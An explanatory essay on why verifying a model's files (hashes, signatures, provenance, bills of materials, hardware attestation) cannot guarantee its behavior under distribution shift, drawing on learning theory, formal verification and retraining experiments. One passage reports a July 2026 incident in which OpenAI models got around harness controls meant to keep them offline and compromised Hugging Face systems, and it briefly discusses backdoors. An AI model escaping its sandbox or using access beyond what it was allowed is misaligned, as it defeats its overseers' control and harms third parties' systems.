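# Why verifying a model's exact components cannot guarantee its deployed behavior

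## What component verification checks and what it leaves out

Component verification checks that the parts of an AI system are exactly the intended ones and have the recorded origin. It deals mostly with artifacts, the stored files that make up a model release. These are the weights (the numbers learned in training), the tokenizer (which cuts text into the units the model works on) and configuration files. The weights, together with the code and settings around them, determine the function that the model computes. OpenSSF (the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body) points out that the team that trains a large model is usually not the team that puts it to use, so users need a way to tell whether the files they received are the ones the maker released. They can use hashes, digital signatures and provenance records to check this.

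These checks do not guarantee that a system built wholly from verified parts will behave in use as its documentation and test results led everyone to expect. People often assume they do, though few would defend that claim explicitly, because the same reasoning works for most of what they buy. For example, an honest label on a sealed jar is strong evidence of what is inside. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry standard for protecting software between its authors and its users, is based on this comparison. A list of software components is like a food label, and SLSA's rules are like the clean factories and tamper-proof lids that make the label credible.

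This reasoning has even more support in conventional software. Liu and Tsai (2026) report in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that over 96% of the packages in a release of the Debian operating system produce the same bytes when built twice under deliberately varied conditions. Anyone can therefore confirm that such a package came from its published source code. Any review of that code then also applies to the program, and SLSA is meant to let reviews carry over in this way.

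A seal on a jar shows that the contents haven't changed, so it preserves only what someone already knew about them. The jar's maker knows from long experience how the recipe affects people who eat it, and a programmer can read source code line by line. The comparison with models fails because no one can yet read several billion weights and work out how a model will answer a question it hasn't been asked. Most knowledge about a model comes from running it on test inputs, and a signature preserves that knowledge only as far as the tests went.

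The groups that promote model signing are mostly careful not to overstate what it verifies, but they sometimes lapse. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, write that the new format lets organizations verify the "integrity, provenance, and trustworthiness" of models. A cryptographic check can establish integrity and much of provenance, but not trustworthiness. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry's Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), suggests that signing makes producers immune to claims of negligence when a model fails. A paragraph later, CoSAI concedes that signing does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness, which depend on the training process and data, and tells producers to test as well.

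### How signing a model works

A model release might contain three files: weights, tokenizer and configuration. The publisher's signing program first computes a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that in practice changes if any bit of the file changes. SHA-256, a common hash function, returns 256 bits whether the file holds a page of settings or a terabyte of weights. For very large files, the program can hash portions in parallel.

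Next the program lists the file names and their hashes in a manifest. CoSAI warns that signing each file separately, though simpler, could allow mismatched versions to be combined. For example, a new tokenizer with old weights might pass every check, since each file would have its own valid signature. A single manifest covering all the files prevents this. The program can also hash the manifest to give the entire model a single identifying number.

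The publisher then signs the manifest with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed that exact list. The OpenSSF Model Signing format stores the signature in a separate file alongside the model, so the weights can be signed without being repackaged.

A leaked private key lets a thief sign malicious models in the publisher's name. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, reduces this risk by avoiding long-lived keys. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the training program logs in under its own identity or its developer's and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a transparency log. The publisher can monitor the log for signings it did not authorize, so a rogue insider cannot secretly issue a model in its name. Proof of the log entry lets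 users check the signature after the certificate expires.

When a user receives a model, their program validates the manifest's signature, then hashes every file on disk and compares the results with the hashes in the manifest. The check succeeds only if the signature is valid and $H(f_i) = h_i$ for every file $i$, where $H$ is the hash function, $f_i$ is a received file and $h_i$ is its hash in the signed manifest. OpenSSF recommends checking when a model reaches a public hub, when someone selects it for deployment and when someone builds another model from it. CoSAI proposes another check just before the model loads into memory, because files can change on disk after the download.

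Model signing has spread faster than signature checking. According to CoSAI, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalog since March 2025. But *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) describes enforcement as still manual at the serving end, where the model is downloaded.

After a successful check, the user can conclude that the holder of a particular identity signed a list of exactly the bytes now on the user's disk. The check covers only the time since signing. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, joint guidance from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) and agencies of seven other countries, warns that such methods verify integrity only against the source and do not cover changes made before publication.

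### Records of origin, contents and running software

SLSA's *Software attestations* explains that a bare signature conveys only a single bit, so the signer and verifier must agree beforehand whether that bit means "we made this", "this is fit for some purpose" or something else. An attestation is an explicit signed statement that a given artifact, process or running program has a particular property. In the widely used in-toto format, each statement has a subject, which identifies the artifact by its hash, and a predicate, which contains the claim about it.

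Provenance is the record of who made an artifact, from what inputs and by what steps. An attestation in SLSA's format lists the builder, the build command and the inputs. For a model, a full record would contain the training recipe, meaning the data, code, architecture and settings. From this record, a reader can conclude that builder B declares it made artifact X by running process P on inputs I.

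How far that declaration can be trusted depends on the builder. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) points out that a valid signature shows who produced a statement and that nobody altered it afterwards, but not that its claims are true or that it includes every relevant fact. SLSA's higher levels make false records harder to produce, mainly by securing the build machines. They are meant to counter attacks like the one on the software company SolarWinds, where intruders planted a program in the build system that inserted malicious code into each build. SLSA does not cover the quality of the code or the producer's motives, so a malicious program can have flawless provenance. SLSA's own example is SpySheriff, a supposed anti-spyware program that its producers meant to do harm.

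A bill of materials is an inventory of what a system contains. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) set out minimum elements for an AI bill of materials in seven groups, covering the inventory document itself, the system, its models, its datasets, its infrastructure, its security properties and its performance indicators. The entry for a model includes its hash, architecture, training methods, known limitations and any earlier model it descends from. If the bill's author has no access to the model file, the hash entry should read "unknown". The performance indicators are security benchmarks and operating figures such as uptime and latency. The examples do not include accuracy at the system's job, though the bill can link to a model card that reports it. A reader can conclude from a bill that its author claims the system contains the listed parts. The working group cautions that a bill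 is not sufficient even for security, its intended purpose, unless users connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners.

Unlike signatures, provenance and bills of materials, which describe things at rest, hardware attestation concerns a running program. Some processors can isolate a program from the rest of the machine, compute a hash-like "measurement" of the isolated software and sign the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* describes one use, in which a model's maker ships encrypted weights and approves the measurement of one serving program. The customer's machine receives a single-use challenge and returns signed evidence for it, and a key server releases the decryption key only if the measurement is on the approved list. In a small demonstration with synthetic evidence, the key server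 released a placeholder key for the approved measurement and refused it for a changed one.

The key server's operator may conclude from real evidence of this kind that genuine hardware was running software with measurement M when it answered the challenge. According to the foundation, a measurement identifies the expected software but does not establish that it is safe. If an approved program has a function for exporting the weights, approval does not remove it.

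CoSAI also allows signed statements in which a named party declares that a model reached a certain score on a certain test. These come closest to describing the model's behavior, but they require someone to run the test first.

### What verification secures

Verification is still useful because it protects against substitution and tampering. *Position: Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, notes that attackers have already exploited some weaknesses in the open-model supply chain. With a signed manifest, anyone who checks can detect whether a hub or mirror site has altered a model.

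A hash comparison exposes any change made to a model's weights after signing, whatever its effect on behavior. This gives it an advantage over behavioral tests when an attacker adds a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when a hidden trigger appears. Ordinary tests will probably miss the backdoor because the tester does not know the trigger. However, if the attacker planted the backdoor during training, the signed weights already contain it and the comparison will not reveal it.

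Verification also lets test results from one copy of a model apply to another. For example, a laboratory might test a model and a clinic might download what should be the same release. If the hashes match, the clinic has the weights that the laboratory tested, and the laboratory's results apply to the clinic's model as long as the clinic uses the same code and settings. Without the comparison, the clinic might be relying on tests of a different file with the same name. Verification also helps with fault investigations. If a model starts giving bad answers but its hash still matches, investigators can rule out file corruption.

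The eight-country guidance sensibly recommends both component verification and performance testing. It advises organizations to keep a registry of the specific model versions they have verified, tested and approved, and to test performance separately, at the start and periodically afterward. The testing advice is recent. The change note for the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), the Australian edition of the guidance, lists tests that models "behave as expected" among the revision's main additions.

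### Behavior and distribution shift

Behavior is a property of a whole system over a range of inputs. Besides the weights, that system includes the serving stack, which is the hardware, compiler, numerical code, sampling code and routing that turn weights into answers. It also includes the harness, which is the product software around the model, including its system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the user's own words), memory handling, tools and default settings.

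The range of inputs matters just as much, because a word like "accurate" has no definite meaning until someone specifies accurate on what. If $S$ is the system, $D$ the distribution from which inputs come and $\ell$ a measure of how bad an answer is, then the average error is

$$R_D(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[\ell(S(x), x)].$$

A hash of the weights identifies one component of $S$, and a thorough set of attestations might identify most of the others. But $D$ depends on who uses the system, where, and for what, and no release file contains it.

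Distribution shift occurs when a model is used on inputs or in conditions that differ from those in its training and testing. Imagine a phone app that names garden birds from photographs. Its makers took 95% of their pictures in summer and 5% in winter, when the light is poor and many birds have changed their plumage. Suppose the app gets 96% of summer pictures right and 60% of winter ones. Its held-out score, the performance on test examples from the same distribution as the training data, is then 0.95 × 96 + 0.05 × 60, or about 94%. Someone who installs the app in January gets only 60%. The file is the same one that scored 94%, so its hash still matches and its signature is still valid.

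### Three steps that need evidence of their own

Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, offers a rule that makes the gap precise. Each source of evidence has a fixed list of properties that it is able to establish. Whatever an item of evidence $e$ may claim, it counts only for the properties that are also on its source's list:

$$\mathrm{TrustedProps}(e) = \mathrm{properties}(e) \cap \mathrm{Cap}(\mathrm{source}(e)).$$

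In Koch's framework, a claim stands only if the trusted properties of its evidence together include everything the claim requires, and no item of evidence contradicts it. Koch gives the example that a bill of materials cannot establish that a system meets its requirements merely by listing the components. The framework is a design proposal, not an experimental finding, but this part of it needs only elementary logic.

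The claim that the bird app is right nine times in ten in winter must be supported by a measurement of its accuracy on winter photographs. A signature establishes identity and integrity, provenance establishes origin, a bill of materials lists components, and hardware attestation identifies the running software. Even together, these checks do not measure accuracy on winter photographs, and adding more certificates of the same kinds would not provide that measurement.

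Predicting a model's behavior from its verified components therefore requires three inferences: from the training recipe to the weights, from the weights to the running system, and from that system to its behavior on new inputs.

The step from recipe to weights matters when people judge a model by how its maker produced it, or expect a retrained version to resemble the last one. Someone who holds the final weights and tests them directly does not need to reason from the recipe. Training starts from a seed, a number that sets random choices such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Running the same recipe with a new seed generally produces different weights, and so a different hash. The resulting models may also behave differently, because a recipe can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data but diverge on other inputs, which researchers call underspecification.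 The relevant evidence comes from experiments that repeat the training with only the seed changed, then compare the models on stress tests, which are inputs chosen to reveal behavior that the held-out score does not measure. The eight-country guidance recommends reproducible builds, in which users assemble a model from its published components and compare checksums. A match would tie one set of weights to one recipe, but it would not cover a later retraining.

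A signature on the original release does not cover the many changes that can be made before a model runs. Many people run a quantized copy, which stores the numbers at lower precision to save memory, and Liu and Tsai stress that a signature on the original weights does not settle which quantized copy a user should accept. According to *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025), every such transformation requires a new measurement and a new signature. Customers of a hosted service are worse off because they receive answers but no file they could hash. In an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif observes that Sigstore signs model files at rest but does not cover the outputs, and that no production system signs each output in a way that ties it to a specific model version.

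The harness can matter more than any of this. Kainan and Hershman discuss an incident of July 2026 in which OpenAI models, during internal security evaluations, got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised systems at the model hub Hugging Face. Kainan and Hershman note that isolation, tool access and task limits were properties of the harness, not of the weights. A hash of the weights would have been the same whether the controls were tight or loose. Researchers can find out how far running systems depart from the released weights by comparing the answers of hosted services with those of a reference copy. Engineers' incident reports show what went wrong in services whose weights had stayed the same.

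Suppose a user knows the exact weights and has attestations for every layer of software around them. Together, these components determine how the model responds to any given input, at least if the random choices in sampling are fixed too. But a response can be determined without anyone knowing what it is. The bird app's files already determine its response to tomorrow's photograph, and its makers still have to run it to find out what that response is. Whether the response is correct depends on which bird comes to the feeder, which the files don't determine.

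Evidence about how a model will behave on new inputs therefore has to take those inputs into account. Learning theory can be used to work out what test results imply about untested cases, and under which assumptions. Stress tests before release can sample conditions that the makers foresee, and monitoring after release can detect some that they did not. Field studies of an unchanged model in a new setting, such as a different hospital, are especially informative. Because the files and software are the same, a drop in performance has to come from the patients, the equipment or the way people use the system.

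## What theory says about a known model on new inputs

A model's exact weights, code and settings determine its answer to any input, so someone who has them all could in theory compute a full table of its behavior before anyone used it. This is the best argument that verifying a model's components is enough to establish how it will behave, and in principle it is correct.

In practice the table is far too long. A color image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers with 256 possible values each, so there are roughly $10^{7398}$ different images. There are about $10^{470}$ possible prompts of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. No computer can work through either list, so people have to reason from a sample or find a proof that covers many inputs at once.

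Even with unlimited computing power, the table would contain only the model's answers, and judging them also requires the right answers. For some tasks, such as sorting a list, the input is enough to check whether an answer is right. For the bird app, the right answers have to come from outside the files. Working them out for new inputs without looking at the birds requires an assumption about how those inputs relate to the old ones.

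### Many models with the same score

Developers usually choose a model by its held-out score. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, examined how much that score leaves open. Their definition starts from a class $\mathcal{F}$ of functions that a given architecture can compute. A training pipeline takes data from a distribution $P$ and returns some function $f$ in $\mathcal{F}$ with a low average error $R_P(f)$. Many functions may come about equally close to the lowest error possible. With a small tolerance $\varepsilon$ for "close", one can write this near-optimal set as

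$$\mathcal{F}^* = \{\, f \in \mathcal{F} : R_P(f) \le \min_{g \in \mathcal{F}} R_P(g) + \varepsilon \,\}.$$

A pipeline is underspecified if it could return many different members of $\mathcal{F}^*$. This does little harm while inputs come from $P$, because all the members have nearly the same average error there. On another distribution, the members may behave very differently from one another. A pipeline that checks only the held-out score cannot select for members that perform well on the new inputs, so it returns one more or less arbitrarily.

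A hash identifies which member of $\mathcal{F}^*$ a user has. But if the main evidence about that member is its held-out score, the same evidence applies to all the others, including those that will do badly on new inputs.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from a more familiar kind of failure, which they call structural. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink because doctors had marked the lesions they already thought cancerous. Ink predicted cancer in the training data, so the best-scoring model had to use it, and retraining would have reproduced the fault. In an underspecified pipeline, by contrast, a model without the fault could score just as well, and whether training produces such a model may depend on the seed. Their experiments found underspecification in trained networks in several fields, but their simpler examples show the mechanism more clearly.

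### Two forecasts from the same data

One of these examples is an epidemic forecast with only two unknown parameters. In the SIR model, each of $N$ people is susceptible, infected or recovered. The disease spreads at a rate $\beta$, and an infected person stays infectious for $D$ days on average. The numbers of susceptible people $S$ and infected people $I$ then follow

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\beta\,\frac{I}{N}\,S, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \beta\,\frac{I}{N}\,S - \frac{I}{D}.$$

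At the start nearly everyone is susceptible, so $S/N$ is close to 1 and the second equation becomes $dI/dt \approx (\beta - 1/D)\,I$. Infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$. We can estimate this difference from early case counts, but we can learn almost nothing else about $\beta$ and $D$ from them.

Suppose one forecaster settles on $\beta = 0.5$ and $D = 5$, and another on $\beta = 0.4$ and $D = 10$. The first has a growth rate of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 per day and the second 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Both expect infections to double every 2.3 days, and both fit the early data equally well. Infections peak when $S/N$ has fallen to $1/(\beta D)$, and solving the equations up to that moment gives the share of people infected at the peak:

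$$\frac{I_{\max}}{N} = 1 - \frac{1 + \ln R_0}{R_0}, \qquad R_0 = \beta D.$$

The first forecaster uses $R_0 = 2.5$ and predicts that about 23% of people will be infected at the peak, while the second uses $R_0 = 4$ and predicts about 40%. In a city of a million people, their predictions differ by about 170,000 simultaneous infections.

D'Amour and colleagues generated their data from the SIR model itself, so the model's form was exactly right. They still found pairs of parameters that fitted the early data identically but predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart. The fitting program's starting value of $D$ determined which pair it returned.

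Verifying the forecast's components wouldn't help choose between the two, because the right choice depends on how long patients stay infectious. Epidemiologists use outside data, estimating $D$ from the course of the infection and $\beta$ from people's contacts.

The same ambiguity occurs in real data. A polygenic risk score predicts a trait from many genetic variants, some of which occur together so often that one can replace another in the score. Using the UK Biobank, a large British health database, D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores for pressure inside the eye, each with a different choice among these interchangeable variants. The scores performed about equally well on British test subjects, but their performance varied much more on subjects classed as non-British. A score's rank in the first group poorly predicted its rank in the second (the rank correlation was 0.135, where 1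 is perfect agreement).

### A shift aimed at one network

Neural networks often have more parameters than training examples, and then many settings of the weights can fit the data perfectly. D'Amour and colleagues studied a simplified network whose error they could calculate exactly:

$$f_W(x) = \theta^{\mathsf{T}} \sigma(Wx).$$

Here $x$ is the input, $W$ is a matrix of random first-layer weights that training does not change, $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function and $\theta$ contains the second-layer weights that training fits. The random matrix $W$ acts as the seed. The numbers of training examples, neurons and input dimensions grow together in fixed proportions. In that limit, any two independent draws of $W$ give models with indistinguishable held-out error, but the two functions differ from each other nearly as much as functions with that error can.

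They then shifted the test inputs by adding the same small vector to each one. When they chose the vector to increase the error of a model with a particular matrix $W_0$, that model's error rose up to threefold. A model with an independently drawn matrix had almost the same error as before. Simulations with 80 input dimensions matched the calculation.

Having the exact weights is an advantage here because the damaging direction depends on $W_0$. Someone with the weights could search for that direction, while someone who knew only the training recipe could not. But the weights contain no information about whether inputs will move in that direction once people use the model. The researchers also chose this shift deliberately. The threefold rise shows how much damage can occur in a toy network despite an equal held-out score, but it does not estimate the effect of an ordinary change of setting.

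### What a bound on the new error requires

How much can one say about a model's error in a new setting without any right answers from there? Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound for classifiers that choose between two labels. For any classifier $h$ in a class $\mathcal{H}$,

$$\epsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \epsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(D_S, D_T) + \lambda,$$

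where $S$ stands for the source, or old setting, and $T$ for the target, or new one. One of their examples is a spam filter that a company trains on one group's email and then gives to a new user.

The term $\epsilon_S(h)$ is the filter's error on the old group's email. The company can estimate it from messages that the group has already marked as spam or not spam.

The middle term measures how much the old and new email differ in ways that filters in $\mathcal{H}$ can detect. Two filters may disagree more often on one collection than on the other. The divergence $d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ is twice the largest such gap in disagreement rates over all pairs of filters in $\mathcal{H}$. Measuring it doesn't require labels for the new email, because we can see that two filters disagree without knowing which is right. In practice, researchers approximate such divergences by training a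 classifier to tell old messages from new ones, and the more accurate the classifier is, the larger the estimated divergence.

The last term is the lowest combined error that any single filter in the class could achieve:

$$\lambda = \min_{h' \in \mathcal{H}} \left[\, \epsilon_S(h') + \epsilon_T(h') \,\right].$$

This term is small if a single rule would work well in both settings. But it includes $\epsilon_T$, an error rate in the new setting, so the company cannot calculate the term without labels from the new user.

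To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the filter that achieves $\lambda$. On the new email, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate on the new email exceeds their rate on the old email by at most half the divergence. On the old email, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Combining these three facts gives the bound.

Suppose the filter has an error of 3% on the old email and half the divergence is 8%. If the new user has roughly the same idea of spam as the old group, $\lambda$ might be 2%, and the filter's error on the new email is at most 13%. If the new user considers the old group's favorite newsletters spam, $\lambda$ might be 40%. The bound is then 51%, which is useless when there are only two labels. The new user's unlabeled email could be identical in both cases.

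For large networks, the bound is more useful for explaining error on new inputs than for calculating it. The full theorem includes a penalty for estimating the divergence from limited samples. This penalty depends on the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the class $\mathcal{H}$ is. With a VC dimension of one million, modest for a neural network, the penalty alone exceeds 100% unless there are hundreds of millions of unlabeled examples from each setting.

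### Two worlds with the same inputs

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) showed in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that no method can get around $\lambda$ in general. They imagined points spaced evenly along a line. The old setting consists of the odd-numbered points, all labeled 0. The new setting consists of the even-numbered points, whose labels the learner doesn't see. Those labels could be all 1 or all 0, and the learner receives the same data in both cases. Whatever classifier it produces, the error rates on the even points in the two cases add up to 1, so in at least one case the classifier is wrong half the time or more.

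Their theorems concern learning methods, but the argument also applies to a finished model with a verified hash. Suppose the bird app only has to decide whether a photograph shows a robin, and its owner has run it on a thousand unlabeled winter photographs. Its outputs could all be correct or all be wrong, and the files, photographs and outputs would be the same in either case.

Researchers often assume "covariate shift", meaning that the inputs change in frequency but any given input keeps the same right label. This assumption does not exclude the trick with the labels. The example with the odd and even points satisfies it because no point occurs in both settings, so no point has to keep its label. Photographs are similar, since hardly any photograph turns up twice. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues proved that covariate shift does not guarantee success when combined with only a small divergence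 or only a small $\lambda$. A small divergence and a small $\lambda$ together are enough, with or without covariate shift.

Using unlabeled data from the new setting can even increase the error there. A common technique gives more weight to old examples that resemble the new inputs. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues constructed two tasks with the same divergence and almost the same $\lambda$. With enough data, reweighting cuts the error in the new setting from 100% to zero in one task and raises it from zero to 100% in the other.

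Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, studied how to estimate an existing classifier's accuracy in a new setting. They assumed that the full distribution of inputs and labels in the old setting, $p_s(x, y)$, and the exact distribution of inputs in the new one, $p_t(x)$, are both known. They proved that even this information determines the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if it also determines $p_t(y \mid x)$, the probability of each label given the input in the new setting. Without assumptions about how the two settings differ, it doesn't determine that probability, so the classifier's accuracy can't be determined either.

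Suppose a model declares a patient ill whenever the patient coughs. At the old clinic, 10% of patients are ill, and 90% of the ill and 10% of the healthy cough. The model misses the illness in 1% of all patients and wrongly flags another 9%, so its error rate is 10%. At a new clinic, half the patients cough. This could be because the illness has spread to half the patients, while the ill and the healthy cough as often as before. The error rate is then still 10%. It could also be because the clinic attracts people with coughs, while patients with and without coughs are each as likely to be ill as before. The model is then wrong about half of the coughing patients and a few of the others, and its error rate is about 26%. Someone who only counts coughs at the new clinic cannot tell which error rate applies.

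Garg and colleagues conclude that every method of estimating accuracy from unlabeled data depends on some assumption about the shift, stated or not. General measures of how much a model has learned do not remove the need for such an assumption. Li (2026), in *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance*, trained small language models on two artificial datasets. One had a rich background pattern that was irrelevant to the test task, and the other had less pattern overall but more that was relevant to the task. Models trained on the first dataset scored higher for total structure learned in all three training runs, but models trained on the second were more accurate on shifted data in two of them. Li designed the datasets to produce this reversal, so the result shows that the two measures can rank models differently but not how often they do.

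### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification can cover a whole set of inputs without trying each one. The user specifies a set $X$ of inputs and a set $Y$ of acceptable outputs, and a program tries to prove that $f(x)$ lies in $Y$ for every $x$ in $X$. The program may find a proof, find a counterexample or run out of time.

Many leading verification tools pass ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Take a tiny network that computes $\max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$ for $x$ between −1 and 1. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so the sum lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. If the tool splits the range at zero, one term is always 0 in each half, so the output is at most 1. These two short calculations prove the claim for infinitely many inputs, but a large network may need an enormous number of splits.

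In the 2026 round of an annual competition between these tools, the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94% (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). One long-standing set of problems concerns ACAS Xu, 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, each with five inputs and about 13,000 parameters. The first attempts to verify these networks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed less than two minutes for each problem.

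People choose the competition's problems with the tools in mind, so the 94% is not a success rate for neural networks in general. The competition's vision transformers have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, and they classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Its largest network has 138 million parameters but accounts for 18 problems, some of which change only a single pixel. Current language models have billions of parameters. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) called neural network verification an open problem, and the 2026 organizers repeat the phrase.

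Many inputs have no proof even when a network is trained to be easy to verify. One such network in the 2026 competition classified 84% of a standard set of small photographs correctly, but only 66% were both classified correctly and provably certain to keep that classification when every pixel could change by up to 2/255 of its range.

A proof of this kind relies on correct answers supplied from outside the model. Someone labels a photograph of a bird, and the user assumes that imperceptible changes to the pixels leave the label correct. The proof then covers every image within that small range of changes, but not a new photograph of another bird. Some verification problems cover broader sets of inputs. In one, the tool must prove that a network correctly reads every slanted version of a handwritten digit that a second network can generate from a range of settings. This is a proof about distribution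 shift, and its usefulness depends on whether real handwriting slants in the ways the second network can produce.

The network that runs can also behave slightly differently from the one in the proof. According to Ladner and colleagues, many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, while computers round their numbers. Different software can therefore return slightly different outputs from the same weights. When an output lies very close to the specification's limit, rounding may determine whether it meets the specification. The organizers fixed one version of the software to make their rulings repeatable, but they acknowledge that this doesn't settle such cases for other versions. Verification tools also have bugs. The organizers counted 94 results from the fourth-placed tool as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, against one from the winner. They hope eventually to require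 proofs that a separate program can check.

Language models are much larger, and they generate responses by sampling at random from a probability distribution. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes existing verification techniques as not readily applicable to them. It instead bounds the probability of a harmful response to one fixed prompt. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) write in *BEAVER* that this method can show that a model is unsafe but never that it is safe. They developed a method that can do either.

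BEAVER takes a prompt and a program that passes or fails any complete response. It builds a tree of possible responses and always extends the most probable unfinished one. The total probability of the responses that have passed is a lower bound on the chance that the model's response will pass. Adding the probability of the unresolved responses gives an upper bound. For example, if responses with a total probability of 60% have passed, 15% have failed and 25% are unresolved, the chance of passing is between 60% and 85%. The researchers call a prompt risky if the upper bound is below 90% and safe if the lower bound is at least 90%.

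They tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on 300 prompts per task, all containing instructions meant to provoke bad behavior. In the toxic language task, they certified Llama-3.3-70B as risky on 279 prompts and safe on one. They certified the much smaller Qwen3-4B as risky on 54 and safe on 142. Each prompt took about two minutes.

These guarantees are real and apply to models of a useful size, but they are narrow. Wadhwa and colleagues state that the guarantees hold only for the verified weights, the prompts studied, one sampling setting and responses up to a fixed length, which was 16 or 32 tokens in the experiments. A response counts as toxic if the checking program marks it as toxic. A reworded prompt needs its own verification, although testing a random sample of prompts allows statistical conclusions about the collection they came from.

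### Worst cases and ordinary cases

The impossibility results show that for any method there is some world in which it fails. This is a much weaker claim than that a model will probably fail in a new setting. A robin in the snow is still a robin, and nobody expects to find a setting where all the labels are reversed. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues themselves remark that people, animals and machines clearly carry over what they have learned from one setting to another. In the random-feature network, too, a shift that tripled one model's error barely raised the error of an independently drawn model.

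Garg and colleagues followed their impossibility proof with a method that often predicts accuracy in a new setting well, using the classifier's confidence in each answer. Suppose a classifier is right on 94% of labeled examples from the old setting. The method finds the confidence level that 94% of those examples exceed, then counts how many unlabeled examples from the new setting exceed the same level. If 80% do, it predicts an accuracy of 80%. Its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods on blurred and otherwise corrupted images, newly collected versions of old test sets, unfamiliar subgroups and several shifts from real applications.

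It succeeds when confidence falls roughly in step with accuracy, as it evidently did in most of these tests. The researchers point out that it must fail on some other shifts, and a user cannot tell from unlabeled data which kind they face. With a single labeled winter photograph, the user could distinguish a world where the bird app is always right from one where it is always wrong. A few hundred labeled photographs chosen at random would be enough to estimate its winter accuracy to within several percentage points.

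## Retraining experiments with image, medical and text classifiers

Labeled examples from a new setting can also show how much a model's behavior there depends on the random seed used in training. Researchers run the same training pipeline many times, changing only the seed, and check that the resulting models have nearly equal held-out scores. They then stress-test every model on the new examples. If the results are similar, testing any one model would have predicted the others, but if they vary widely, the seed affected something the held-out score doesn't measure.

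Low scores alone don't show that the copies differ, because they may all share a structural fault, like the skin-cancer classifier's reliance on ink. D'Amour and colleagues applied this design to trained networks in several fields, so they compared the spread in scores with the spread on the standard test and checked whether held-out scores predicted which models did best. They also checked whether the differences were too large to be due to chance in the choice of test examples. In most experiments they changed only the seed, so they expected to understate how many different models a pipeline could produce.

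### Fifty copies of an image classifier

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 models of ResNet-50, a standard network for classifying photographs, on ImageNet, a standard image collection for training and testing such networks. On average, the models classified 75.9% of the standard test images correctly, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. The stress tests were ImageNet-C, which adds artificial damage such as blur or snow to the same images, and ObjectNet, which contains new photographs of objects in varied positions and surroundings.

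The researchers repeated the experiment with 30 copies of BiT, a larger network. All 30 started from the same weights, pretrained on a far larger image collection. The copies differed only in how the researchers set up and seeded fine-tuning, a shorter second round of training on ImageNet. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation in percentage points in parentheses.

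| Test images | 50 ResNet-50 models | 30 BiT models |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The spread in the ResNet-50 models' scores was more than twenty times as large on pixelated images as on the clean originals. The test has 50,000 images, so independent errors would produce a standard deviation of less than 0.2 points. A model's score on the standard test also poorly predicted its rank on damaged images.

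The effect depends heavily on how the images are damaged. Changes in brightness barely separated the models. BiT, a larger model with more pretraining, was more accurate on every test, but its behavior still depended on the details of fine-tuning. Its copies differed less than the smaller model's on pixelated images but more on images with altered contrast.

Models with similar overall accuracy can also disagree about individual images. The ResNet-50 models had similar accuracy on ObjectNet, but a typical pair gave different answers for 51% of the photographs, compared with 25% of standard ImageNet images of the same kinds of object.

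### Eyes, skin and kidneys

The same study included medical models intended for real use. One detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten versions of it with different seeds, then tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random diseased eye above a random healthy one. AUC varied more between models on the new camera than on the standard test (one-sided p = 0.007).

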